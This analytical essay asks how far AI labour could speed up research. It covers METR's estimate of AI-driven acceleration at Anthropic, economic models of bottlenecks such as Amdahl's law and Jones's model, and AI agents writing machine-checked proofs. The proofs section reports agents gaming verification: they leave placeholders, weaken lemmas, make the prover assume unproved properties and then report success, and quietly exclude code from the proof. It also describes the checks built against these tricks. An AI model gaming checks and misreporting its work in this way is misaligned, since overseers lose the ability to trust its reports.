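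Published code from AI organisations supports the same conclusion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations on GitHub and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. Their rate was already unusually low in early 2024, at about 50%, so agents explain only part of the difference.

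The gains from AI shrink at later stages of production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Anthropic's engineers now each produce about eight times as much code as they used to, but The Decoder reports that the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled how small the gain might be. If engineers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and each piece of code needs as much other work as before, then even instantaneous coding would only double their output. On this reasoning, an eightfold increase suggests that, because code is easier to produce, people are building things they would previously not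 have bothered to build. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

### AI research as a test case

AI labour has gone furthest in AI research, and there is now an outside estimate of its effect on a company's overall pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Its main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

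METR judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR gave other causes less weight because computing power had not begun to grow faster, and a hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

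Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, earlier guesses were mostly lower. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

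Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company said its models had not reached that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had now met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. On 9 November, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. Anthropic therefore now expects a sustained doubling, and METR's estimate is consistent with that, but neither Anthropic nor METR has shown that current models alone produce one.

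In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported much larger gains, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered such answers very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already objected to a staff survey because its sample was small, because of how it was framed, and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Controlled trials have also become difficult. In February, METR (2026) called the data from its latest trial unreliable, partly because many developers now refuse to work without AI and because it is hard to time somebody who runs several agents at once.

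Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would have to be converted into a figure for overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a case in which everybody at an AI company simply works several times as fast. Its guess is that overall progress would double at a factor of about five, and it says that a model from the AI Futures Project would put the factor at about eight. Anthropic's own estimate implied about forty. If five is right, a doubling of progress would imply that staff are about five times as fast, and that the reported factor of 12 is too high or applies only to the newest model.

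All these figures describe AI that mostly assists people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a reply in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Forethought asked its five interviewees to imagine the more extreme case that Dickson has in mind, in which 30 AI copies replace each employee of an AI company. Each copy has the employee's skills but works 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900, while computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate.

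The researchers thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. Others expected abundant labour to get more out of each experiment by removing subtle mistakes, stopping bad runs early and choosing better questions. They expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. But some methods work only at large scale, so small experiments can't reveal them.

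They gave these answers in March 2024, when none of them had seen anything like such a fleet. Anthropic has since reached roughly the bottom of their range with AI that still works mainly as an assistant. AI research is also an unusually favourable case, because most of its experiments run on computers. One interviewee pointed to robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, where data from the physical world would arrive extremely slowly compared with the thinking available. He suggested that the best use of the extra thinking in such fields might be to design laboratories that return results faster.

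## How extra labour turns into progress when other inputs are scarce

In Dickson's third step, a vast increase in workers leads to little improvement in results. This could happen either because the workers get in one another's way or because they run short of something other than labour, such as measurements or computing time. Economists have models of both, but the models' predictions depend heavily on a few numbers that are hard to measure.

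### Workers who get in each other's way

In a field where labour is the only input, a thousand times the labour gives 1,000^*a* times the output, where *a* is the parallelisation exponent. That is about 178 times the output at *a* = 0.75, 32 times at 0.5 and 4 times at 0.2. Even an exponent of 0.5 would make the third premise false for such a field, because 32 years' progress in one year is disruptive.

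*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, uses an exponent of 0.75 and calls it conservative. It also cites evidence that the true value is above 0.5. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists lower estimates from older studies, ranging from 0.10 to 0.56, which would turn a thousandfold increase in labour into 2 to 48 times the output. But several of those studies relied on patent counts, which also change when patent law changes.

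Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to estimate the exponent directly in *Estimating Idea Production*. For the chess program Stockfish, they found 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. They measured input by tests completed per day, so this estimate describes the return to extra experiments better than the return to extra programmers. For the productivity of the whole US economy, they found 1.33, which would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. However, the standard error was 0.82, so the estimate is compatible with both diminishing and increasing returns. They also cite a meta-analysis that found strongly diminishing returns, with an average exponent of around 0.2 and higher values in studies that measured labour.

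AI workers may crowd each other less than people do. When a profession grows, it has to recruit people who are less suited to it, and this looks like crowding in the data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes about half of the apparent loss from crowding to this decline in suitability. AI systems would avoid that part of the loss because the thousandth copy is as able as the first. If progress scales with labour raised to the power 0.75, removing half of the loss would raise the exponent to about 0.88. A thousandfold increase in labour would then speed up progress about 420 times instead of 178.

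Copies still duplicate work. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated AI "laboratories" working in parallel reached higher accuracy sooner than one working alone. But they cost about $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and sometimes ran similar experiments before they could see each other's intermediate results.

Extra speed avoids the crowding problem, since a worker who thinks faster doesn't need more colleagues. With an exponent of 0.5 on the number of workers, 900 times as many workers at ordinary speed multiply output by 30. Thirty times as many workers, each thinking 30 times as fast, multiply it by about 164. That is far more than the 2 to 20 times that Forethought's interviewees guessed for the same increase in labour in AI research, so most of them must have been thinking of limits other than crowding.

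### Ideas that get harder to find

A larger workforce also uses up the easier problems sooner. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of 6% or 7% a year. If that continued, chipmakers would need a thousand times as many researchers as today in about a century to keep the same pace. The researchers found rising effort and falling productivity per researcher wherever they looked.

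The usual equation for this treats crowding and harder ideas separately:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{a} A^{-\beta}.$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, the left-hand side is its growth rate, *S* is the number of researchers and *α* is a constant. The higher *β* is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate *g*, technology eventually grows at *ag*/*β*. We can therefore estimate the ratio of *a* to *β* from historical data much better than we can estimate either one. Bloom and colleagues estimated *β* at 3.1 if *a* is 1 and at 2.4 if *a* is 0.75, which gives nearly the same ratio in both cases.

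Erdil and colleagues found that 67 years of American data held about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. They couldn't even show, at the usual significance level, that the number of researchers had affected productivity. Most people will still believe that it did, but they need reasons other than this data.

Two versions of the model that fit the past equally well can predict very different gains from a sudden increase in labour. Suppose a workforce becomes a thousand times as large and stays that size for five years, nothing else is scarce, and technology would otherwise have grown by 1.25% a year. With *a* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4, progress starts at 178 times the normal pace. The first year brings about 62 years' worth of ordinary progress, but the fifth brings only about seven, because by then the easier ideas have gone. The five-year total is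 about 110 years' worth. With *a* = 0.2, and *β* reduced to keep their ratio the same, the total is about 18.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same equation to calculate the research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade. Effort would have to jump to about 21 times its present level and then grow by 40% a year, reaching about 620 times the present level by the end of the decade.

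In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the main problem is ideas getting harder to find. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published per year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by any measure they could find, stayed constant or slowed. In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes had appeared in the previous 20 years. By 2015, the share was 50%. They acknowledge that each measure has flaws. One index of "disruptive" papers, for example, doesn't count AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, as disruptive. They consider it very clear that progress has declined relative to effort, but less clear how total progress has changed.

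Narayanan and Kapoor argue that science produces too many papers. Scientists can read only some of them, so in a crowded field they rely on papers that are already widely cited, and new ideas go unnoticed. Universities also reward the number of publications, which makes risky projects a poor career choice. On this view, adding AI workers is like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. It could even slow progress, because researchers would waste time building on a larger number of faulty results. Narayanan and Kapoor had already found machine-learning errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields.

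This is a good reason not to count papers as progress, but it is a weaker forecast for AI labour, because AI workers don't need tenure and can read everything. People still have to notice and trust whatever they find. Much also depends on the kind of output, since a corrected map of a neuron doesn't compete for readers the way a large number of speculative papers does.

### Amdahl's law

Now suppose that labour isn't the only input. Take a project that lasts one year, in which a share *p* of the time goes on steps that AI can make *k* times as fast. Those steps now take *p*/*k* of a year and the rest still take 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

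$$\text{speed-up of the project} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

If AI makes a fraction *p* of a project's work *k* times as fast, Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, says the whole project can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), however large *k* becomes. If AI can speed up half the work, making that half ten times as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. If AI can speed up nine tenths of the work, the same tenfold improvement makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and the limit is 10 times.

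Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied Amdahl's law to whole fields. He guessed that AI might address 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, which would allow a speed-up of up to tenfold. For commercial aviation he guessed 30%, which would limit the speed-up to about 1.4 times, since people still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and convince regulators. These shares are illustrative, and he warns that they may change once AI passes some threshold.

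The law holds exactly when the steps are fixed and done one after another. If a team analyses old data while it waits for new cells to grow, faster analysis may save no time. But better analysis might show that half of the planned experiments are unnecessary, which would also shorten the part of the work that was assumed to be fixed.

Amdahl's law also describes how long one project takes, which is different from how fast a field moves. A three-year trial will still take three years, but a field with enough laboratories could run a hundred such trials at once, and extra AI labour could design them all. Whether the field then moves faster depends on whether it can get more laboratories, so the calculation has to include money.

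### Jones's model

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) presents a four-part model that includes money. Jones is an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, and is not the Jones who worked with Bloom.

The model divides research into tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and analysing them. Progress depends on the output of every task. Machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, do some share of the tasks, and people do the rest. Each machine has a productivity, and the model compares its output per dollar with a person's. The substitutability parameter, theta (*θ*), determines how well high output in one task makes up for low output in another. The research team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make as much progress as it can.

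Theta (*θ*) determines which kind of average is used to combine the outputs of different tasks. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one rises to 100, the ordinary average (*θ* = 1) is 50.5, the geometric mean (*θ* = 0) is 10, and the harmonic mean (*θ* = −1) is 1.98. The harmonic mean would never pass 2, however much that task's output grew. At minus infinity, only the worst task counts, so the result is still 1. Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts, so it corresponds to a theta of −1.

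Jones's main examples use this value and assume that a third of research spending goes on machines, because people account for about two thirds of it in US and OECD figures. If all existing machines became infinitely productive at their present tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law with *p* = 1/3 gives a speedup of 1.5 times.

The difference comes from whether the team can make use of the money it saves. Making a third of the work free gives the first factor of 1.5. Spending the saved third of the budget on the tasks that people still do raises spending on those tasks from two thirds of the budget to all of it. That gives another factor of 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. In general, if *R* is the share of spending that went to the tasks AI doesn't take over or improve, the limit is 1/*R* when the savings can't buy anything useful and 1/*R*² when they can.

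| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending left (*R*) | Limit if savings buy nothing useful | Jones's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks, plus a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks, plus nine tenths of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |

In the top row, AI does only half of what machines now do, and buildings, materials and instruments account for the rest. The bottom row assumes that every telescope and centrifuge also becomes infinitely productive, so it doesn't vindicate the most optimistic forecasts. If AI takes over nine tenths of the human tasks but only half of the machine tasks, Jones's formula gives a factor of about 18 instead of 225.

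The last column also assumes that the team can buy more of the remaining inputs at today's prices. Jones defends this on the grounds that research is only about 3% of the economy. The assumption is reasonable for a single laboratory that needs another technician, but less reasonable if thousands of AI-rich laboratories all want the same few electron microscopes, because the price of microscope time will rise until most of the savings are gone. For an input that nobody can expand within five years, the second-to-last column is the better guide.

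### What cheap experts would do

Jones was mainly interested in machines far better than people. Dickson's AI workers are only as good as human experts, but there are a great many of them. This difference matters less in Jones's model, because an expert who costs a thousandth as much adds as much progress per dollar as one who is a thousand times as productive. His equations therefore also cover a thousandfold supply of expert labour for the same money.

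Suppose that AI takes over some share of the human tasks and leaves all the existing machines as they are. With theta at −1 and a third of spending on machines, the rate of progress rises by these factors:

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | AI at a tenth of the human cost | AI at a thousandth | AI for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 5.7 | 6.25 |
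| 100% | 3.4 | 8.0 | 9 |

Replacing all human labour at a thousandth of the cost would make progress only 8 times faster, far short of the 178 times that the crowding exponent alone would suggest. So if Jones is right about theta, Dickson's third premise looks fairly reasonable for a field with an ordinary mix of people and equipment. An eightfold speedup would still be a large change, but it would require an AI that can do everything the people in the field do and someone who can keep buying more equipment.

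In a field that uses hardly any equipment, people might account for 99% of spending. If AI takes over all of their work at a thousandth of the cost, the same formula gives a factor of nearly 600. If AI takes over only 90% of their work, the factor is about 53, because the tenth that people still do becomes the bottleneck.

### How far to trust theta

The value of −1 comes from a study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated theta for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. But their estimates rely on variation in the people working on projects, not in the machines. Jones says in a footnote that the same principles apply. Perhaps they do, but how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one may differ from how well clever analysis makes up for missing measurements.

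He also points out that a computer now does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye almost without limit, and they didn't lead to explosive progress either. This is good evidence that theta is well below 1. It is weaker evidence that theta is −1, because nobody knows how slowly economics would have advanced without computers, and harder questions could have hidden part of the gain.

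The maximum speed-up depends heavily on the exact value of *θ*. If AI did nine tenths of human tasks for free and the machines stayed the same, the limit would be 6.25 times at *θ* = −1, but about 4 times at −2 and 16 times at −0.5. At zero there would be no limit. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also stress bottlenecks, but their model has no such limit. It multiplies together the productivity of four stages, from asking a question to testing the answer, so a thousandfold gain at one stage is a thousandfold gain overall unless another stage gets worse.

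AI research allows a rough check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers as separate inputs, and cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, 900 times the labour with no extra computing would speed up progress 1.5 times at *θ* = −1 and about ten times at *θ* = 0. Forethought's interviewees guessed 2 to 20 times, so even the most cautious of them expected weaker bottlenecks than Jones's median field has. METR's finding that AI had already raised Anthropic's pace about 1.7-fold also suggests weaker bottlenecks, although its margin of error easily includes 1.5. A firmer answer would need more detailed figures on experiment spending than companies publish.

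The bottlenecks will probably weaken over time. Jones's multiples are "short run" in the sense that they measure the jump in the rate of progress at the moment AI arrives, with the state of the field held fixed, rather than progress over the next five or twenty years. As the field advances, ideas may get harder to find and the gain may fade, as in the calculation with Bloom's figures, but people will also have time to change how they work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that with thinking so abundant, it would be worth devoting millions of years of it to designing the best possible experiments and extracting all the information in the data. Simulations could replace some experiments, investors would have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories, and AI might help to build better instruments.

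Another of the essay's replies to the bottleneck argument is that technology as a whole could advance quickly even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a model of a cell. A footnote in the essay gives a more pessimistic equation, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and progress grows only with the logarithm of their number. With the units he suggests, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about sixfold, which is close to what Jones's model gives when AI takes over nearly all human tasks.

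Other economists expect bottlenecks to last for decades. Agrawal and colleagues report a model by Charles Jones and Tonetti in which automation raises economic output by only 4% after 20 years and 19% after 40, because the tasks that improve slowest hold back the others. That result is about the whole economy, where much more has to change than in a single field of research. Still, Benjamin Jones's examples of computers and telescopes also cover decades, long enough for people to reorganise their work around them. He cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's point that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people still did a large share of the research, partly because new tools create new tasks.

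Bottlenecks can also be nested. If AI makes proving a thousand times as fast but doesn't speed up modelling, a guarantee that a drone won't hit anybody will take almost as long to produce as before.

For most plausible values of *θ*, the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones shows this by calculating what a tenfold acceleration would require. At *θ* = −1, it is impossible until AI has taken over roughly half of the human tasks, however good the AI is. If AI does 60% of them, machines must become about a hundred times as productive, and if it does 80%, ten times as productive is enough. Quality still matters, but often mainly because it increases the number of tasks AI can take over, since nobody will hand a task to an AI that does it badly.

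That share is measurable in principle. Jones points to PaperBench, a test that split the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system tested in 2025 could do 21% of them. Replication doesn't involve choosing a research question, and machine learning needs no wet laboratory, so the figure is weak evidence about biology or physics. A similar list of tasks for cell modelling would have to include growing the cells.

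## Writing machine-checked proofs

Writing a formal proof takes little besides human labour, a computer and some free software. If AI could take over almost all of that labour, progress could become hundreds of times as fast under Jones's model. AI agents have now written enough proofs for a first comparison with real projects, where people report cutting human labour by factors of 4 to 350. These figures cover different kinds of proof, and most depend on a guess about how long people would have taken without AI.

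### How a proof gets built

A proof assistant displays the goals, which are the statements that still need a proof, and the facts available for proving them. The user types a command called a tactic, which solves a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Suppose we want to prove that if *P* and *Q* are both true, then *Q* and *P* are both true. One tactic splits the assumption into two facts, *P* and *Q*. Another splits the goal into two goals, *Q* and *P*. The user then solves each goal with the matching fact.

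A small program in the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks each proof. If the user offers *P* as a proof of *Q*, the assistant stops at that line, prints an error and shows the goal that is still unproved. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) feed this information back to an AI agent, which revises its proof and tries again up to thirty times.

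The kernel removes much of the supervision that AI labour needs elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues had to read two whole papers to find that the agents' research wasn't good enough. But if a thousand agents attempt the same theorem and 999 write nonsense, the kernel will accept only the valid proof, and nobody has to read the rest. Agents can also work on different parts of a proof at the same time. Once people have settled the statement of a lemma (a smaller theorem that helps to prove a larger one), agents can use it elsewhere in the proof before anyone has proved it.

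The kernel alone doesn't catch all cheating, though. Proof assistants have placeholder commands that let people leave gaps to fill later, and an agent can use them to make an unfinished proof look finished. It can also delete a difficult lemma or weaken its statement. Kan and colleagues therefore added automatic checks that ban placeholders and new assumptions and confirm that the original lemma is still there. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes an agent that couldn't prove some properties of a cryptographic routine, so it made the prover assume them and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. He couldn't ban that automatically, because there are good reasons to leave some code out of the proof, so a person had to keep watching for it.

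### What proofs have cost people

The best-known human baseline is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and decides what other programs may do. This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives seL4's size as 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly. The original verification took about 20 person-years, or 40,000 hours, which is more than four and a half hours per line of C. The proofs have since grown to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle.

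The seL4 proofs show that the kernel's C code does what an abstract specification requires. Most of the individual theorems are narrow. One, for example, is that if the kernel has no pointers to nonexistent objects, swapping two capabilities (the tokens that give a program access to memory and other resources) won't create such a pointer. Experts proved it in three steps, using tactics and lemmas that the team had developed for this kind of reasoning. seL4 was hard to verify largely because there were so many such theorems and they depend so heavily on one another.

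CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates, also took several person-years and has been in development for about twenty years. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, discussed below, surveyed landmark verification efforts from 2008 to 2022 and found a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. The figure for seL4 is about 435. At the median rate, a program of seL4's size would take 3.4 person-years, about a sixth of what seL4 took, so an estimate of human effort based on lines of code can be wrong by a factor of six.

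In mathematics, the nearest equivalent to these projects is Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which contains most of the 270,000 theorems mentioned earlier. The most famous single project is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a proof that had obsessed him for much of 2019 and that he still had small doubts about. A team led by Johan Commelin completed it and found only minor errors. According to Lean's developers, the team did this without fully understanding the proof, because Lean kept track of what remained to be shown. Formalising known mathematics evidently doesn't always require the insight that produced it, so merely competent AI workers could be well suited to it. The developers don't say how many hours either project took, so neither can serve as the baseline for a speed-up.

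### From one theorem in ten to whole libraries

Language models were bad at this kind of work until recently. An early system called FVEL, trained on seL4's own proofs, proved only 88 of 1,077 test theorems. GPT-4 proved at most 27% of an easier selection, in which many theorems needed only a one-line proof. Both did worse than Isabelle's Sledgehammer, an older tool without a language model, which can prove about 40% of a broad sample of seL4 theorems. On CompCert, one AI system proved 19% of 501 theorems in 2020, and another proved 48% of a subset of 118 in 2024.

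The first large improvement on seL4 came in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues trained a small, seven-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 proof steps from the project, each with an explanation of its purpose. They excluded steps from the theorems they planned to test. The model proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 52%. On a subset of 105 theorems, it proved one without the training or any extra context, and 57 with both. But the extra context consisted of the definitions and lemmas that experts had used in their own proofs. This was a large hint, because finding the right lemmas among tens of thousands is a considerable part of the job.

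In the same experiment, the model proved 37% of the theorems with five attempts at each and 52% with 256 attempts. Almost half of the theorems therefore seem to have been beyond this model. If all the theorems had been equally hard and the attempts independent, proving 37% in five attempts would imply a 9% chance of success per attempt, and 256 attempts would have been enough to prove practically all of them. A thousand more copies of the model would have added little, and only a better model or better hints could have made a large difference.

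*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines similarly small models with older tools. The system proposes one proof step at a time and checks each resulting goal for a counterexample, which would show that the goal is false. For one theorem about adding machine numbers, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to situations the system had already seen, and just over half of the rest led to false goals. If the search fails, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof from the most promising points.

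This system proved 77.6% of the theorems, and 69.8% of those from parts of seL4 that it had not seen in training. However, the theorems it proved accounted for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, because it was much better at short proofs. It proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs exceeded ten lines. Success rates that count every theorem equally therefore overstate how useful these systems are.

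General coding agents then overtook these specialised systems. In the spring of 2026, two of the best general models still seemed very bad at seL4 proofs, but they had been tested without being able to look through the project's files, as a human newcomer would. When He, Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 the theorem about swapping capabilities, both misused the project's main tactic and cited lemmas that didn't exist, even after several rounds of error messages.

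Kan and colleagues gave an agent that freedom. They used Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.7, and tested it mainly on Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Its harder lemmas can each take an expert hours or days to prove. They deleted the proof of each of the 4,257 lemmas in its four core modules, one at a time, and asked the agent to write a new one. The agent had no internet access and could not see the project's history. It proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. It also proved all 217 lemmas from a verification of parts of Rust's standard library, and all 318 in a library about regular languages, of which earlier AI systems had proved about one in eight.

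The run on Iris took about 16 days. Because each lemma's proof could assume the other lemmas, thousands of agents could have taken one lemma each and finished the library in under five hours, which is how long the hardest lemma took. This is about as close as any real task comes to a parallelisation exponent of 1.

But experts had already done part of the work by dividing the theory into 4,257 lemmas with proofs of manageable length. Kan and colleagues' data on three files show how much this helps. The developers of a Lean version of Iris had divided those files into 72 lemmas, where the Rocq version has 49. The agent proved 90% of the smaller lemmas on the first attempt but only 76% of the larger ones. In a new project, somebody has to find a good division first, and that work is much less parallel because a failed proof often shows that one of the lemmas was wrong.

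The model had also probably seen Iris before, since its proofs have been public for years. Kan and colleagues argue that it did not simply recall them, because the model's proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases. The 72 Lean lemmas are better evidence against recall, since nobody had written Lean proofs of them, but the model could still have learned the ideas from the public Rocq proofs. The tests show that agents can reconstruct proofs that people know to exist, but not whether they can prove something nobody has proved.

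In mathematics, much of the work consists of formalising known results, so that distinction matters less. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of formalising advanced mathematics in Lean, compared Claude Code with a simpler agent setup. There were 20 problems on which Claude Code succeeded and the simpler agent failed. In 18 of them, both followed the same mathematical plan but the simpler agent stopped with one or two gaps left, so persistence seems to have mattered more here than having a better idea. For Bézout's theorem, on the number of points two curves share, the simpler agent wrote 442 lines and left the central argument unfinished, while Claude Code wrote 1,740 lines and completed it. The median cost on the 20 problems was $56 for Claude Code and $120 for the simpler agent.

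### How much human time the agents save

A high success rate doesn't guarantee a large saving in human time, because the theorems an agent can't prove may be the ones that take people longest. He, Li and colleagues estimated the saving by giving their system the opening lines of a human proof and recording how many lines it needed before it could finish the proof alone. By this measure, it saved 71% of proof-writing effort. But no person took part in the experiment, and the average gives a one-line proof the same weight as a hundred-line one.

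Several projects in 2026 recorded how long the work took. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved that one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq programs, preserves their meaning. Paraskevopoulou guided the agent but wrote none of the proof, which took about 96 hours and came to 7,800 lines. Human experts had previously needed several months for a closely related stage, and their proof was 5,300 lines long. If "several" means three to six, the agent was five to ten times as fast. However, the experts' months included working out the method, and Paraskevopoulou gave the agent their finished proof as a template. People would also have been faster the second time.

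Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for contracts that run as code. The borrow checker prevents unsafe use of references to data. With Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the job took him 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months, about four to five times as long. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply some of the new strategies, including one for reasoning about function calls that took two days. This is probably the most informative of these comparisons for large new proofs, although the baseline is only an estimate.

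Philipp used GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 to write security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada that allows formal proof. The agents' code and annotations produced about 44,200 proof obligations, small statements that each need a proof, and automatic solvers proved nearly all of them. The first three components took 16 hours of human supervision and €150 of model use. One of them was FrodoKEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar implementation and proof, while supervising the agent took six hours. This is a 40-fold reduction in human time, which Philipp lowered to 20-fold to allow for review and for writing the agent's instructions.

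This baseline is at least real, but it covers only one developer working on one component, and Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. The proof is also modest, since it shows that the FrodoKEM code is free of errors such as reading beyond the end of an array, but not that it computes the right key. The agents did prove that some simpler routines compute the right result, but Philipp gives no human comparison for those.

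Theorem Labs claims the largest speed-up, which it puts at over 350 times on the proofs. Its agents translated the 1,276 statements of a textbook, *Logical Foundations*, from Rocq into Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original. The agents did 97% of the statements unaided. People spent about 15 hours solving six very hard ones, and the agents then finished the remaining 33. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years for the whole job.

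Theorem Labs estimates the proofs at 2.5 person-years of work. It says it applied the median rate of 2,558 lines per person-year to 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 person-years. To get 2.5, one has to apply the rate to the roughly 6,000 lines of Rocq that Theorem Labs translated. The rate also comes from projects such as seL4 and CompCert, which may be poor guides to a textbook translation.

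The 15 hours also exclude the time people spent building the tools, including a program that writes the statement each proof must establish. If the tools took one person-year, the project cut human time by less than a factor of three. They can be reused on other Rocq code, though, so the saving would grow with each new translation. The tools also divided up the work. Agents never succeeded when they had to translate a statement together with more than nine others it depended on, but they did much better when they could treat the earlier statements as finished.

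| Project | What the agents proved | Human comparison | Factor saved | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move borrow checker | A new result about a language | Estimate of 5–6 months | 4–5 | Lean's developers |
| CertiCoq stage | A variation on a known proof | "Several months" for a related proof | 5–10 | Paraskevopoulou |
| FrodoKEM | Absence of run-time errors | One junior developer, six weeks | 20–40 | Philipp |
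| *Logical Foundations* | Equivalence of translations | Estimate from lines of code | 350 | Theorem Labs |

The factor rises as the job becomes more repetitive and the human baseline less reliable, so what the agents did can't fully explain the differences. None of these comparisons is a controlled trial, and all the figures come from the people who did the work or built the tools. Failed projects are also less likely to become papers. Philipp says he completed every component he attempted, but few others report this.

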